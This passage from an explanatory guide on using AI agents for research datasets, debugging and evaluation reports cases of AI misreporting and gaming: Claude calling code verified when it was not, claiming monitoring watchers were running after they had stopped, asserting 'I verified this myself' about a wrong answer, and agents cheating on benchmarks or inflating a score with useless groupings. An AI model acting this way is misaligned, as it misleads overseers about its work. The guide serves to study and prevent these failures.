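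They also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with the judges'. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 means that both sets of scores rank the transcripts in the same order. The result is encouraging but rough, because with only 40 transcripts the 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.93. The transcripts also covered 12 behaviors, with three or four for each, so a judge could be unreliable on one behavior without much effect on the overall correlation. A researcher who relies on the score for one behavior should label a few dozen transcripts of that behavior herself.

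The tool suits her own problem less well. Whether a document contains an answer is a factual question, and Gupta and colleagues warn that the judge may not reliably decide whether a solution is correct or a task is complete. The tool also makes up the replies to a model's tool calls, so it can't show how the model behaves when its actions have real effects.

### Labels, duplicates and splits

In the researcher's training set, a question is labeled unanswerable if the script deleted the passage containing the answer. The label is wrong if the document repeats the answer elsewhere, such as in a footnote. To catch these errors, an agent can use the altered document to try to answer every question labeled unanswerable, quoting the text it used. The researcher then reads only the items where the agent found an answer.

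A label can be correct and still be too easy to guess. An agent that writes both answerable and unanswerable questions might use words like "exact" or "specific" more often in the unanswerable ones. The model could then learn to refuse questions containing those words without reading the document, and it would score well on a test set with the same flaw. To check for this, she can have another model guess the labels of the 400 test questions without seeing their documents. Half of the questions are answerable, so it should be right about 50% of the time, give or take 5 percentage points. If it scores 65%, the wording reveals the label and the agent has to rewrite the questions. She should run the same check on the training set.

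Generated data also often contains duplicates, because a model that gets the same prompt many times tends to repeat ideas. Identical items are easy to remove. To find near-duplicates, the agent can compute a similarity score for every pair of items and sort the pairs by score. The researcher then reads pairs from different parts of the list and chooses a similarity cutoff. Two questions that differ only in a company's name are probably duplicates, but two that differ only by the word "not" may be worth keeping for the contrast.

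Near-copies also make a result look more certain than it is. Gupta and colleagues let users choose how varied a set should be. At one setting, 50 conversations come from ten scenarios, each with four altered versions. If items come in groups of *m* and the results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* items carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *n* = 50, *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.5, this gives about 17. Altered versions are still useful for testing whether a small change of wording matters, but the report of the result should state how many separate scenarios there were.

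A model may also score well on a test item because the item was in its training data. Inside a lab, an agent can quickly and thoroughly search the training data for long runs of words from each test question. This search misses paraphrases and translations, which may share few words with the original. Finding these requires comparing meaning, and a person has to judge the borderline cases. In the tests built from published papers, Kon and colleagues removed the relevant scripts and used a monitor to check whether agents opened the paper, but neither step removes what a model learned from that paper in training.

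Splitting the data into training and test sets can also create overlap. Suppose the 5,000 questions came from 1,000 documents, five from each, and an agent moved a random tenth of the questions into a test set. Almost every test question would come from the same document as at least one training question. The agent should instead assign whole documents to either set and keep groups of near-copies together. It will do this correctly if the instructions name the unit to split by, and a short script can confirm that no document appears in both sets. The researcher should also deny the agent that writes training items access to the test set, since it might otherwise imitate the test questions without anyone intending it.

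### Provenance and the audit

For each item, she wants the source document, the passage that the script deleted, the model and prompt that wrote the question, the version of the code, and the date. The program that creates the item should record these fields at the same time. If she asks an agent to fill them in afterwards, it may supply something plausible where the information is lost, so it needs explicit permission to write "unknown". Invented values look exactly like real ones, but she can sometimes detect them from the totals. If a tenth of the source pages carry no date and every record in the dataset has one, the agent made some of them up. The source model field needs particular care, because a wrong name there can mislead anyone who later investigates a strange evaluation result.

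The next step is to audit the items. An agent can read all 5,000 and flag those that look wrong. This is worth doing, but the number of flags isn't an error rate, because the agent misses some errors and flags some correct items. To estimate the error rate, a person checks a random sample against the definition.

Say she checks 200 items and finds 6 errors, or 3%. The true rate could be lower or higher. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range

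(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *p* = 0.03 is the share of errors in the sample, *n* = 200 is the sample size, and *z* = 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The interval is (0.0396 ± 0.0255)/1.0192, or about 1.4% to 6.4%. The full set of 5,000 items therefore probably contains between 70 and 320 errors.

A dataset can have an error rate of about 3% even if a sample of 100 items contains no errors. If 3% of all items were wrong, the chance of drawing 100 good ones in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample of *n* items is 3/*n*, so getting it down to 1% takes 300 clean items.

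Whether a 3% error rate is acceptable depends on the use. Her training nearly doubled the number of correct admissions, and a few wrong labels can't explain a change that large. If she wanted to rank two models that are one percentage point apart, the same error rate could reverse their order.

These calculations describe the average over the whole dataset, but agents' errors often cluster, because a script applies the same mistake to every item of the same kind. Suppose her documents come from 25 sources, and one source, a set of 20 scanned contracts, lost its page breaks, so the script deleted the wrong passage from every contract. A random sample of 200 documents is 4% of the dataset, so the chance that it misses all 20 contracts is about 0.96²⁰, or 44%. Even if one contract turns up, it looks like an isolated mistake.

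In a stratified sample, she groups the items by source and checks some from each group. The same 200 checks let her look at eight items from every source. If all 20 contracts are wrong, all eight she checks will be wrong. If only half are wrong, the chance that all eight are correct is less than 1 in 2,000.

She then has to weight the groups by size when she estimates the overall rate. Say the audit finds all eight contracts wrong and 4 errors in the 192 items from the other 24 sources, which are all about the same size. Dividing 12 errors by 200 gives 6%, but the contracts are only 20 of the 5,000 items. The weighted estimate is

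(20/5,000) × 100% + (4,980/5,000) × (4/192) ≈ 2.5%.

This method finds only clusters that match the groups she chose. She can group by source, generating model or date only if the records contain those fields, which is another reason to insist on accurate provenance. After she finds an error, she can also ask an agent to find every other item that went through the same step.

### Freezing a version

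Once the errors are fixed, she freezes the dataset, meaning that nobody changes it again under the same name. This step easily goes wrong, as an ordinary session at Anthropic shows. For its system card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had a grader score transcripts of internal use for the value of the work, and chose examples near the median. In one, an engineer asked Claude to run a script to translate a bank of safety evaluation prompts into six languages.

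Claude found that the cause was an expired access key, guided the engineer through a fix and completed the translation. It then prepared a code change that added the new category of prompts and switched the script to a different login method. It also updated the documentation and answered comments from an automatic reviewer. Claude described the code change as "verified by tonight's run", although some of the code was written after the run. The engineer had to press Claude to run the final version from start to finish. Claude had also overwritten work that a parallel Claude session had saved to the same branch of the code.

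Anthropic counts the session as largely successful, which seems fair, since the translations existed and the engineer caught the gap. The claim was also partly true, because there had been a successful run. A simple record would have exposed the problem even if the engineer had missed it. When the script finishes, it can save the code's version number and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the output files. If the code submitted for approval has a different version number, the run doesn't cover it. The script should write this record itself, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's summary.

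A run can also succeed even though the translated prompts no longer test the same thing. If a translation turns a dangerous request into a vague one, the model under test will look safer in that language than it is. The researcher can treat each language as a group in the audit and have a fluent speaker read 30 prompts in each, 180 in total. An agent can translate the prompts back into English as a first filter, but if the same model does both translations, the second may hide mistakes in the first.

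Frozen data must also stay the same when its source changes. Almost all of Nasri and colleagues' virus requests include a latest release date, so newly published sequences don't alter the correct count. Gupta and colleagues' tool produces different conversations each time, even with the same settings. They advise quoting the settings with every result, which lets others run a comparable test. To repeat exactly the same test, a researcher also has to save the prompts that the tool produced. This works only for single-question tests, because in longer conversations the simulated user reacts to each reply.

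If somebody finds an error after the freeze, the researcher corrects it in a new version with a new name. Old scores apply only to the old version, so to compare a new model with an earlier one, the researcher runs both on the corrected set.

### One model family in every role

One Claude agent may write the questions, a second may label them, and a third may grade a new Claude model's answers. This is convenient and often the default for a lab. But the grader may favor answers that resemble its own. Even an impartial grader can mark wrong answers as correct if the model that wrote the labels and the model being tested make the same mistakes.

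If 8 of the 200 labels in a test set (4%) are wrong, two equally good models can score 8 percentage points apart. Suppose each model answers 184 questions correctly, or 92%. One model is from the same family as the labeler and makes the labeler's 8 mistakes and 8 others. The grader marks the shared mistakes as correct, so this model scores 192, or 96%. The other model is unrelated to the labeler and answers those 8 questions correctly, but the grader marks them wrong. With its 16 mistakes on other questions, it scores 176, or 88%. In practice, a model from the labeler's family would share only some of the labeler's mistakes, so the gap would be smaller.

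There is good evidence that the choice of model affects the tests it generates, but less evidence that resemblance between models of the same family is the reason. Gupta and colleagues had several models write questions to test for political bias. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. They also varied which model held the conversations with the models being tested. One of the altered Claude models was instructed to grow more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. It scored about 6 points higher than the normal model on the ten-point scale when Claude Opus 4.1 was the conversation partner, but only 1 point higher with GPT-5. A researcher who used GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was barely present.

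Opus 4.1 may be especially good at drawing out other Claude models, or it may be better at this kind of conversation in general. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because all the altered models were Claude models and Opus 4.1 had written the scenarios and scored the results. The comparison of judges has a similar weakness. The two judges that agreed best with people were both Claude models, but the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' errors, which it says probably helped them.

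Kon and colleagues' results also fit the suspicion but don't prove it. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the research tasks and judged the answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet located the scripts that served as the correct solution. Both models were also tested, and each did best where it had helped to set the standard. The agent with o3-mini came first overall, and the one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest for correct implementation, at 35%. However, Claude may just be better at programming, since its code also ran successfully more often than any other model's, which a program checked by executing the code. The agent with o3-mini fully solved 0.5% of tasks, against 0.4% for the next best, a difference of a task or two.

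Direct tests suggest milder favoritism. Gupta and colleagues asked four Claude models to pick the best of several options and told them that one was their own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored itself least. Claude Sonnet 4 favored itself less when it had more room to reason, mainly because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. The Claude judge in Anthropic's test of suggested next steps also did not automatically favor models. However, a judge can correct for favoritism when it knows which option is its own, but nothing alerts it when it shares a false belief with the model it is grading.

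A researcher can measure the problem in her own data by having models from two companies each write half of the test. Suppose model A scores 90% on the half written by its own family and 84% on the other half, while model B, from the other family, scores 85% and 88% on the same halves. Model A does 6 points better on its own family's half than on the other, and model B does 3 points worse on that same half. If one half were simply harder, both models would do worse on it by about the same amount, so the 9-point gap between the two differences suggests a family effect. With 200 questions in each half, the margin of error on that gap is also about 9 points, so she would want several hundred more questions before relying on it. A precaution that takes less work is to have a model from another company label the items, and have a person decide the ones where it disagrees with the model that wrote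 them.

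## Running and debugging experiments with agents

With the dataset frozen, the researcher can start a training run. Runs fail for many reasons unrelated to the idea under test, such as a broken chip, an expired password or a batch of data that doesn't fit in memory, and most repairs are routine. Several of the near-median sessions in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 include this kind of work. In one, a researcher wanted to change a model's behavior by altering its internal activity. Claude built the tools and ran the experiment. It also traced a broken grader to an outdated access key, fixed a build problem and recovered when an important subagent failed. In another, Claude ran an evaluation of long-form fiction on four snapshots. It refreshed a login token, installed a missing program and added error handling after a crash. It also accidentally terminated its own command line, then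 recovered on its next turn.

### Finding the fault

Suppose the researcher's run stops after six hours with an out-of-memory error, at step 2,140 of 6,000. An agent could probably get it past that point by restarting it with half as much data per step. But she still wouldn't know what went wrong, and she could no longer compare the run with her earlier ones, because the amount of data per step affects what a model learns. So she has the agent follow a fixed procedure.

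The agent first reproduces the fault by restarting the run from the snapshot at step 2,000, with the data in the same order. The run stops at step 2,140 again after 24 minutes. The agent then builds a smaller test by loading the same snapshot on one machine and feeding it only the data for the last ten steps. This causes the error within two minutes, so the agent can now try thirty ideas in an hour.

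Before trying any, it lists the rival causes and what each one predicts:

| Possible cause | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| One very long document in the data for step 2,140 | The error disappears without that document |
| Memory that slowly fills up during the run | Ten steps are too few to cause the error |
| A faulty chip | The error disappears on another machine |
| A recent software update | The error disappears with the previous version |

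The ten-step test has already ruled out memory that slowly fills up. The agent then changes one thing at a time, undoing each change before making the next. The error still occurs on another machine and with the older software, but all ten steps run when the agent leaves out one 400-page contract. If it had made all three changes at once, the error would have disappeared, and she might have sent a working chip for repair.

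The fix is to process the documents in each step one by one and add up the results, which uses less memory and should not change what the model learns. To confirm it, the agent runs the ten steps with the fix and then without it, and the error returns only without it. The agent then reruns the whole experiment from step 0, using a fresh copy of the code that contains the fix and none of its other edits. This takes about 17 hours, compared with 11 to continue from step 2,000. She needs the clean run because she wants to compare it with others, and a debugging session can leave behind changed settings that nobody remembers. If she only needed a trained model, continuing would be fine.

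A fix is harder to confirm when the fault is intermittent, and rerunning the job until it passes only hides the fault. If a job crashes in one run out of five, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) of three clean runs in a row even if the fix did nothing. To get that chance below 5%, a researcher needs 14 clean runs in a row, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 4.4%.

Agents can easily skip testing their explanations because they produce plausible ones so quickly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session about a harness that inserted a one-word placeholder reply after each background result. When the user asked whether the harness needed the placeholder, Claude gave two confident, contradictory answers. It first said no, for a reason related to caching, then said yes, claiming that Anthropic's interface rejects two user messages in a row and citing an outdated line of documentation from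 memory. When the user asked for a test, Claude sent two messages in a row and the interface accepted them. An outside partner gave an early snapshot of the model a machine learning task and had the impression that it debugged failures successfully but tested too few hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions. Researchers can guard against this by asking the agent to give a test result with every cause it names.

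### The upgrade that crashed training jobs

Most of these steps appear in Anthropic's case of the upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude had plenty of crashes to study and a clear difference between before and after the upgrade. It tested environment settings, which change how a program behaves without altering its code, one by one. After finding the debugging flag responsible, it reproduced the crash and then confirmed a fix.

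Testing settings one at a time is thorough but slow, since 60 settings can take 60 tests. An engineer working by hand might instead reset half of them, see whether the crash persists, and repeat with the half that contains the cause, which takes about six tests. But halving can fail if two settings cause the crash only in combination. The slower method is practical for an agent when each test is short and several can run at once.

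Anthropic's comparison of two hours with the usual two to three days relies on its own estimate of how long such work takes, and the company chose the case as an illustration. The case was also favorable because the jobs crashed, which is a clearer signal than a run that finishes with slightly wrong results. Finding the flag also may not fully identify the defect. If jobs had run with that flag before the upgrade, the upgrade changed how some software handles it, and somebody may still need to find out what changed. Removing the flag was still the right first step while thousands of jobs were down.

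Some of the benefit may come from fixes that nobody would otherwise have made. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. This is weak evidence of time saved, because it is one person's guess about work the company had no plans to do by hand, but the drop in errors was measured.

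According to the abstract of a talk at @Scale (2026), an engineering conference, Meta's agent for investigating incidents in its recommendation systems has handled more than 1,000 incidents, matched senior on-call engineers' diagnoses about 80% of the time, and cut the time from detecting a problem to containing it by 60%. The agent compares performance measurements with logs of recent releases and configuration changes, which is a quick way to list possible causes. Because about one diagnosis in five differs from the expert's, it seems sensible that in the next stage of Meta's plan the agent will act on its diagnosis only under supervision, and only where the action is low-risk and reversible.

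### Fewer questions for colleagues

OpenAI's researchers now ask fewer questions about broken runs in the help channel and at office hours. As far as OpenAI knows, those questions did not move to another channel where people answer them. One team stopped its office hours and now spends the time on other improvements to its systems. Agents wrote more text on technical help over the same months, which is consistent with researchers now asking an agent first.

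The drop in questions may have other explanations. OpenAI's graph counts only top-level posts, so it counts a thread with ten questions once and leaves out private messages. Better documentation or more reliable software would also reduce the number of questions. In July and August, OpenAI shut down and rebuilt the service that runs its training environments, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Researchers may therefore have had fewer runs to ask about.

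The pause probably explains little. Teams noticed falling attendance during 2026 in general, and a rebuilt system with new restrictions should produce more questions, at least at first. Researchers also kept working, and experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, on August 7, computing power for models of that class fell a further 59.2% in a week, but growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Because the number of experiments rose, questions per experiment fell even faster than the number of posts.

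More reliable software is harder to rule out as an explanation, and agents may have contributed to that too. OpenAI calls its colleagues' reports of good troubleshooting anecdotal. A stronger test would record who fixed each fault in random samples from January and August. Without that test, the most likely explanation is that agents now handle many of the routine questions, but the size of the effect is unknown.

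Fewer questions can also do harm, because the maintenance team learns from them which parts of the system keep breaking. If fifty agents each work around the same fault, the team that could fix it once may never hear of it. One remedy is for every agent to record its repairs in a shared log that the team reads each week. Fewer questions can also weaken ties between colleagues. One employee told Anthropic that people used to build these ties through small favors, such as getting a script to run. An employee also described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", which is an uncomfortable position for someone who has to judge the agent's explanation.

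### How an agent watches a long run

A language model produces some text or calls a tool, then stops until a program starts it again. Other software must therefore keep restarting an agent for it to monitor a 17-hour training run.

The simplest arrangement is polling, in which the agent checks the run at intervals. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a loop in which, after each check, Claude chooses a delay of between one minute and one hour before the next and prints its reason. It waits briefly when a build is about to finish and longer when nothing is pending. Shorter intervals use more tokens, while longer ones leave hardware idle for longer after a crash. Checking every minute for 17 hours takes 1,020 checks. Checking every hour takes 17, but a crash goes unnoticed for half an hour on average, which wastes 32 chip-hours on 64 chips. Checking every ten minutes takes 102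 checks, and the agent notices a crash after about five minutes on average.

Instead of polling, an agent can use a monitoring script that runs in the background and passes it each new line of output. This often uses fewer tokens and lets the agent respond faster. The script can also filter the output, for example by alerting the agent only when the word "error" appears. Filtering saves more tokens, but the agent will miss anything the filter doesn't match.

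The researcher also needs to know what will stop the monitoring. According to Anthropic's comparison of the scheduling options in Claude Code, a loop inside a session stops when the session closes and doesn't survive a restart. A scheduled task on her own computer survives a restart but needs the computer to be on. A task on Anthropic's servers needs neither an open session nor her computer to be on, but it can run at most once an hour, has no access to her local files and works without asking for permission. If she starts a loop on her laptop and shuts the laptop down for the night, the run will be unmonitored until she starts another loop.

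Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an agent that improves the models that choose which ads to show. After launching a training job, the agent shuts down, and a background system restarts it when the job ends. Before the agent begins, it estimates the total computing power it will need, and an engineer approves the plan. Runs pause or stop when they reach the agreed budget, which limits the damage if a job goes wrong while the agent is off. After a failure, the agent consults a runbook, a list of common faults and what to do about them. It can drop a job that clearly ran out of memory, or one whose loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, suddenly shoots up.

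These rules let the work continue overnight, but dropping every job that runs out of memory can bias the results toward small designs, because larger ones run out of memory more often. The agent should at least list the jobs it dropped and why. Meta reports that the agent's experiments doubled average accuracy over the baseline on six models, and that three engineers covered eight models, when each model used to take two engineers. These are Meta's own figures from a first rollout, and they don't separate the benefit of better waiting from the benefit of the agent's experiment ideas.

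In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* reported that the research team had used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for that frontier model. The report is good evidence of the practice, but it doesn't show how often Codex noticed a problem in time.

### Three false reports that all was well

In the Claude Opus 4.8 session about watching code changes, the user sent a screenshot at turn 1329 and asked whether it showed a problem. It did, because Claude had relied on a test result from before another change was merged. Claude fixed the fault and reported that it was watching again. About forty turns later, the user found the first change still failing. Claude explained that its watchers kept stopping their reports and promised spot checks instead, but the user soon found another failure.

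According to Anthropic, Claude worked out part of the cause at turn 1525. It had started subagents to check the tests repeatedly, but each one exited after a single exchange, even if it reported that it was still polling. Claude had treated every subagent it started as still working. It then decided to run the loop from the main session and use a separate subagent for each check.

This dealt with the exits, but at turn 1682 Claude discovered that its checks had been reading the wrong source, so failed tests still looked pending. The new loop also depended on Claude scheduling its own wake-ups. Claude stopped scheduling them when the conversation moved on to questions about architecture, but kept reporting in its summaries that the watcher was running. When the user asked at turn 2739 whether it was really watching, Claude admitted that it was not.

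A heartbeat would have exposed the dead watchers. At every check, the watcher writes the time and the result to a file, and a separate script turns the latest entry into the status line, such as "last check 14:32, two tests failing". If the entry is more than two intervals old, the script raises an alarm. The script has to be separate because a watcher that has stopped can't raise the alarm itself. A heartbeat would not have caught the checks that used the wrong source, since they ran on time. To catch that problem, the user can add a change that is certain to fail and trust the watcher only after it reports the failure.

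Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview describes another case, in which Claude was reading the right training run but misread its progress. A user was working with Claude on a long technical tutorial about running optimizations on a different kind of chip. The user had already found several mistakes and asked more than once for fact-checking. Claude then reported that a training run was complete, with 100% of its target tokens. When the user doubted this, Claude reread the figure and realized that it was the target, not the progress so far. The loss was also too high for a finished run.

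Such an error could lead the researcher to test a snapshot from step 3,900, believing it came from step 6,000, and conclude that her new data doesn't work. The agent can avoid this by reading the number twice, ten minutes apart. At her run's speed, a count of completed steps would rise by about 60 in that time, while a target would stay the same. Before it reports that a run is complete, the agent should also take a few seconds to confirm that the program ended normally, that the final snapshot exists, and that the loss is within the range of earlier finished runs.

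The largest of the three mistakes came from searching for the wrong error name. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a user who asked Claude to monitor a change affecting classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Claude reported that the first six minutes looked healthy, and an hour later it saw no reason to switch the change off. It had searched the logs for only one error name and found no matches, while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. This happened during a release to customers, but an agent can misread a training log in the same way.

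Once the incident was clear, Claude counted between 37,000 and 54,000 affected requests, but the true figure was about a million. Its count relied on a log line that appears only when a request finishes normally, and many affected requests never did, because users gave up or a one-hour limit cut them off. Later, Claude blamed the incident for an alert that had gone off at 21:34, before the change was live. It had copied the claim from a subagent, even though the subagent had written that the alert came four minutes before the release.

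The agent could have found the problem without guessing the right error name by counting all errors, grouping them by name and comparing the counts with the same hour on the previous day. For the missing requests, it could have subtracted the number that finished from the number that started. If 1,000,000 requests start and 940,000 finish, 60,000 need an explanation, whatever the error log contains. In training, the agent can likewise compare the number of examples sent to the machines with the number processed. For the alert, it only had to check whether the supposed cause came before the effect.

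Anthropic counted this session among 41 of 886 uses (4.6%) in which Claude stated an unverified guess as fact. Those 41 cover all kinds of work, so 4.6% isn't an error rate for monitoring. For the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview cards, Anthropic drew on problems that staff reported, which would not include a false "all is well" that nobody questioned.

### Twelve weeks of experiments at Amazon

These cases come from single sessions, so they can't show how often runs fail over a long project. The most detailed count of failures comes from outside the frontier labs. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which a team at Amazon used agents to improve book recommendations. The project included more than 220 experiments. The team built on AutoResearch, a 630-line program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In that program, a language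 model edits a training script, runs it for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change if the score improves.

The Amazon team worked on two systems. The first learns from customers' purchases which books are similar, and each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several chips. The second sorts books into nested groups, and each experiment took 6 to 52 minutes on one chip. An experiment on the first system cost about 760 times as much as one on the second.

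The team gave the purchase system three agents. The Researcher writes a complete new training script. The Code Fixer rewrites that script before it runs to remove errors that would waste the run. The Criticizer acts only when the best score has risen by less than 8% over five experiments, and then writes two to five sentences suggesting a different direction. None of the agents can change the program that calculates the score.

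Chandran and colleagues identify five kinds of failure. The most frequent was infrastructure trouble, which affected 18% of experiments on the purchase system. In the worst series on the grouping system, 11 of 30 experiments failed because the scoring program ran out of time, and a person had to step in. Agents also repeated failed experiments. At least six times, they tried training for 100 passes over the data, contrary to the instruction file. They made tiny adjustments long after a line of work had stopped producing improvements, and they treated a 15-hour run the same as a 30-minute one. On the grouping system, the agent also raised its main score by creating ever smaller groups, until many contained a single book and were useless for browsing.

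For the purchase system, the measure of success is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books most similar to an earlier one. The scores rose as the team added agents:

| Setup | Best score | Compared with hand-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Four engineer-weeks of hand-tuning | 3.79% | 1.00× |
| Researcher, changing settings and model design only | 3.73% | 0.98× |
| Researcher, rewriting the script | 4.17% | 1.10× |
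| With the Code Fixer | 5.48% | 1.45× |
| With the Criticizer as well | 6.90% | 1.82× |

The table probably overstates what each safeguard contributed. The team added the agents one after another during a single project, so the later setups also benefited from what the team had learned from the earlier ones. Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out this explanation. The 6.90% is also the result from the best of 11 evaluation dates, and the average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the hand-tuned result. The Criticizer advised the team to stop adjusting the model and give it better information about which books customers buy together. The gain that most directly followed this advice was half a percentage point, from 5.48% to 5.98%, about a third of the difference between the last two rows.

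The evidence for the Code Fixer is more direct. In its first pass, it corrected 14 errors in a script, including one that would have run an eight-chip job on a single chip for more than ten hours. The team knew this fault was real because it had already wasted that much time in an earlier job. The uncorrected script never ran, so some of the other 13 errors might have been harmless. In an earlier design, a reviewing agent described the errors and the Researcher had to correct them. The reviewer sent unreadable messages 14 times in a row, and the Researcher repeated the same forbidden operation six times. The Code Fixer removed this exchange by both finding and correcting errors. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that automatic review of every change to its code would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service.

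The team had less success preventing repeated experiments. It kept past findings in an instruction file that carried over between jobs, but agents still repeated experiments that the file listed as failures. A program could prevent this better by comparing each proposed experiment with a list of failed ones and refusing to start any that match.

While testing a new loss function, the Researcher noticed that the purchase system left out about 83% of books because nobody had bought them together with others. Without being asked, it added a method that used the books' text instead, which increased coverage by a factor of 5.8. The find was valuable, but adding the method put two changes into one experiment, which makes the effect of the new loss function hard to isolate. The agent could have reported the gap and tested the text method in a separate run.

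Whether to check a script before it runs depends on how much a failure would waste. If 18% of 14-hour runs fail and each failure wastes the full run, the average loss is 0.18 × 14, or about 2.5 hours per experiment. A ten-minute check that catches 80% of the failures saves about two hours on average. For a 30-minute run with the same failure rate, the check saves about four minutes but takes ten, so it's better to let the run fail and undo the change. The Amazon team did roughly this, using the Code Fixer on the slower system and automatic undoing on the faster one. Chandran and colleagues note that two systems are too few to prove a general rule, but the arithmetic should hold elsewhere. A failed run at a frontier lab can also cost far more than one at Amazon's book recommendation team.

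## Investigating evaluation runs

An evaluation run can finish without an error message and still produce a wrong score. In the invented case, the harness cut nine documents short, and the scores made the model look more cautious than it was. Somebody has to read the transcripts to find such causes, and there are usually too many for one person. Agents can read all of them, but they misread some, so the researcher has to measure how often this happens before she relies on their count.

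### Why a finished run can give a wrong score

Harness faults often leave the model without something it needs. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that reads agents' transcripts and looks for such problems. In InterCode, a public test of agents, the environment lacked software packages that GPT-4o tried to use. *Introducing Docent* reports that adding them raised the model's success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

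A harness can also reveal to a model that it is being tested, and the model may then behave differently than it would with a real user. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark". *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers discovered this only later.

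Sometimes the task or the grader is at fault. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved chance, so their expected results couldn't be reproduced exactly. With these problems fixed and less restrictive software around the model, Opus 4.5 scored 95%. Anthropic reports only the combined effect, so some of the 53-point gain may have come from the change in software.

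Such errors can reverse a comparison between models. The instructions for several METR tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions and stopped at the target failed, while models that ignored the instructions did better.

A model may also decline or abandon a task that it could have solved. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking challenges by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several agents gave up on difficult tasks and claimed in about 30% of their messages that nobody could solve the task with the information provided. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions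 required one in every turn.

Whether to count a refusal as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. If the test measures how useful the model is to customers, a refusal is a failure. If it measures how much damage the model could do if someone got around its refusals, counting them as failures makes the model look safer than it is. Excluding refusals from the score can also mislead. An agent that solves 45% of all tasks and refuses 10% has solved half of the tasks it attempted. But the tasks it refused may be the most dangerous ones, which may also be the hardest, so 50% may overstate the share of all tasks it could solve.

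Other faults inflate scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own evaluation transcripts for cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, some agents looked up answers on the web. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real past bugs in public software, some looked at or installed newer versions of the code. CAISI estimates that at least 0.3% of Cybench attempts and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified attempts succeeded through cheating.

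The cases behind these low averages were concentrated in a few models. On Cybench, CAISI attributes three of the four solutions found online to GPT-5, one to OpenAI's o3, and none to the nine other models it names. CAISI (2025) points out that such loopholes penalize models that keep to the intent of the instructions. Answers can also leak from one attempt to the next. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history left over from earlier attempts.

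Hardware can raise or lower a score. If a test measures speed or sets a time limit, the same model may do better on a faster processor, and the transcript may not show that the hardware changed.

### Confirming which model and settings ran

Suppose the researcher tests a new snapshot on 250 coding tasks, with four attempts at each. It succeeds in 52% of the 1,000 attempts, while the previous snapshot succeeded in 61%. Before she asks why the new one is worse, she has an agent check that the two runs differ only in the snapshot. For each run, the agent lists the model, instructions, tools, token and time limits, processor type, and the versions of the test set, harness and grader. It quotes the line in the run's records where it found each value.

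She needs the quotations because an agent can get even the model's name wrong. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside models, asking Claude to load a dataset of 54 records and build a transcript viewer. Claude labeled every record as the work of Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researcher asked where it had seen that, Claude replied that it had relied on one line in a colleague's description of the dataset and that nothing in the data confirmed it.

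That was a good answer, but the researcher wanted a proper check and told Claude to have a subagent investigate the original run. The subagent reported that it could not identify the model from the run's ID and guessed that it was Claude Opus 4.7. Claude then checked some side facts, such as which codename belonged to which model, but not whether the subagent had found the run. It told the researcher that Opus 4.7 had generated the transcripts and added, "I verified this myself." The researcher eventually asked the colleague who had made the dataset and learned that the model was Haiku 4.5, which had been in the description from the start.

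The investigation had replaced a correct but unconfirmed answer with a wrong one that sounded certain. If the researcher had believed the wrong answer, she could have studied the inner workings of Opus 4.7 to explain a decision that Haiku 4.5 had made. The records of such a run can also name more than one model. In this run, Claude Mythos Preview was the investigator and Haiku 4.5 was the model under test, so a search for model names could have found the wrong one.

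The researcher can tell the agent to provide a single quotation that contains both the run's ID and the name of the model under test, or to answer "unknown" if it can't find one. She can also ask for the subagent's full report, since Claude's summary left out the doubt. If the program that made the dataset had recorded where each item came from, she could have looked up the answer.

### Reading a sample and writing the categories

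Once the settings match, the researcher reads some transcripts herself. Dubois and colleagues warn that people are often tempted to rush or skip this step. Their guide draws on the practice of AISI, CAISI, METR and other testers.

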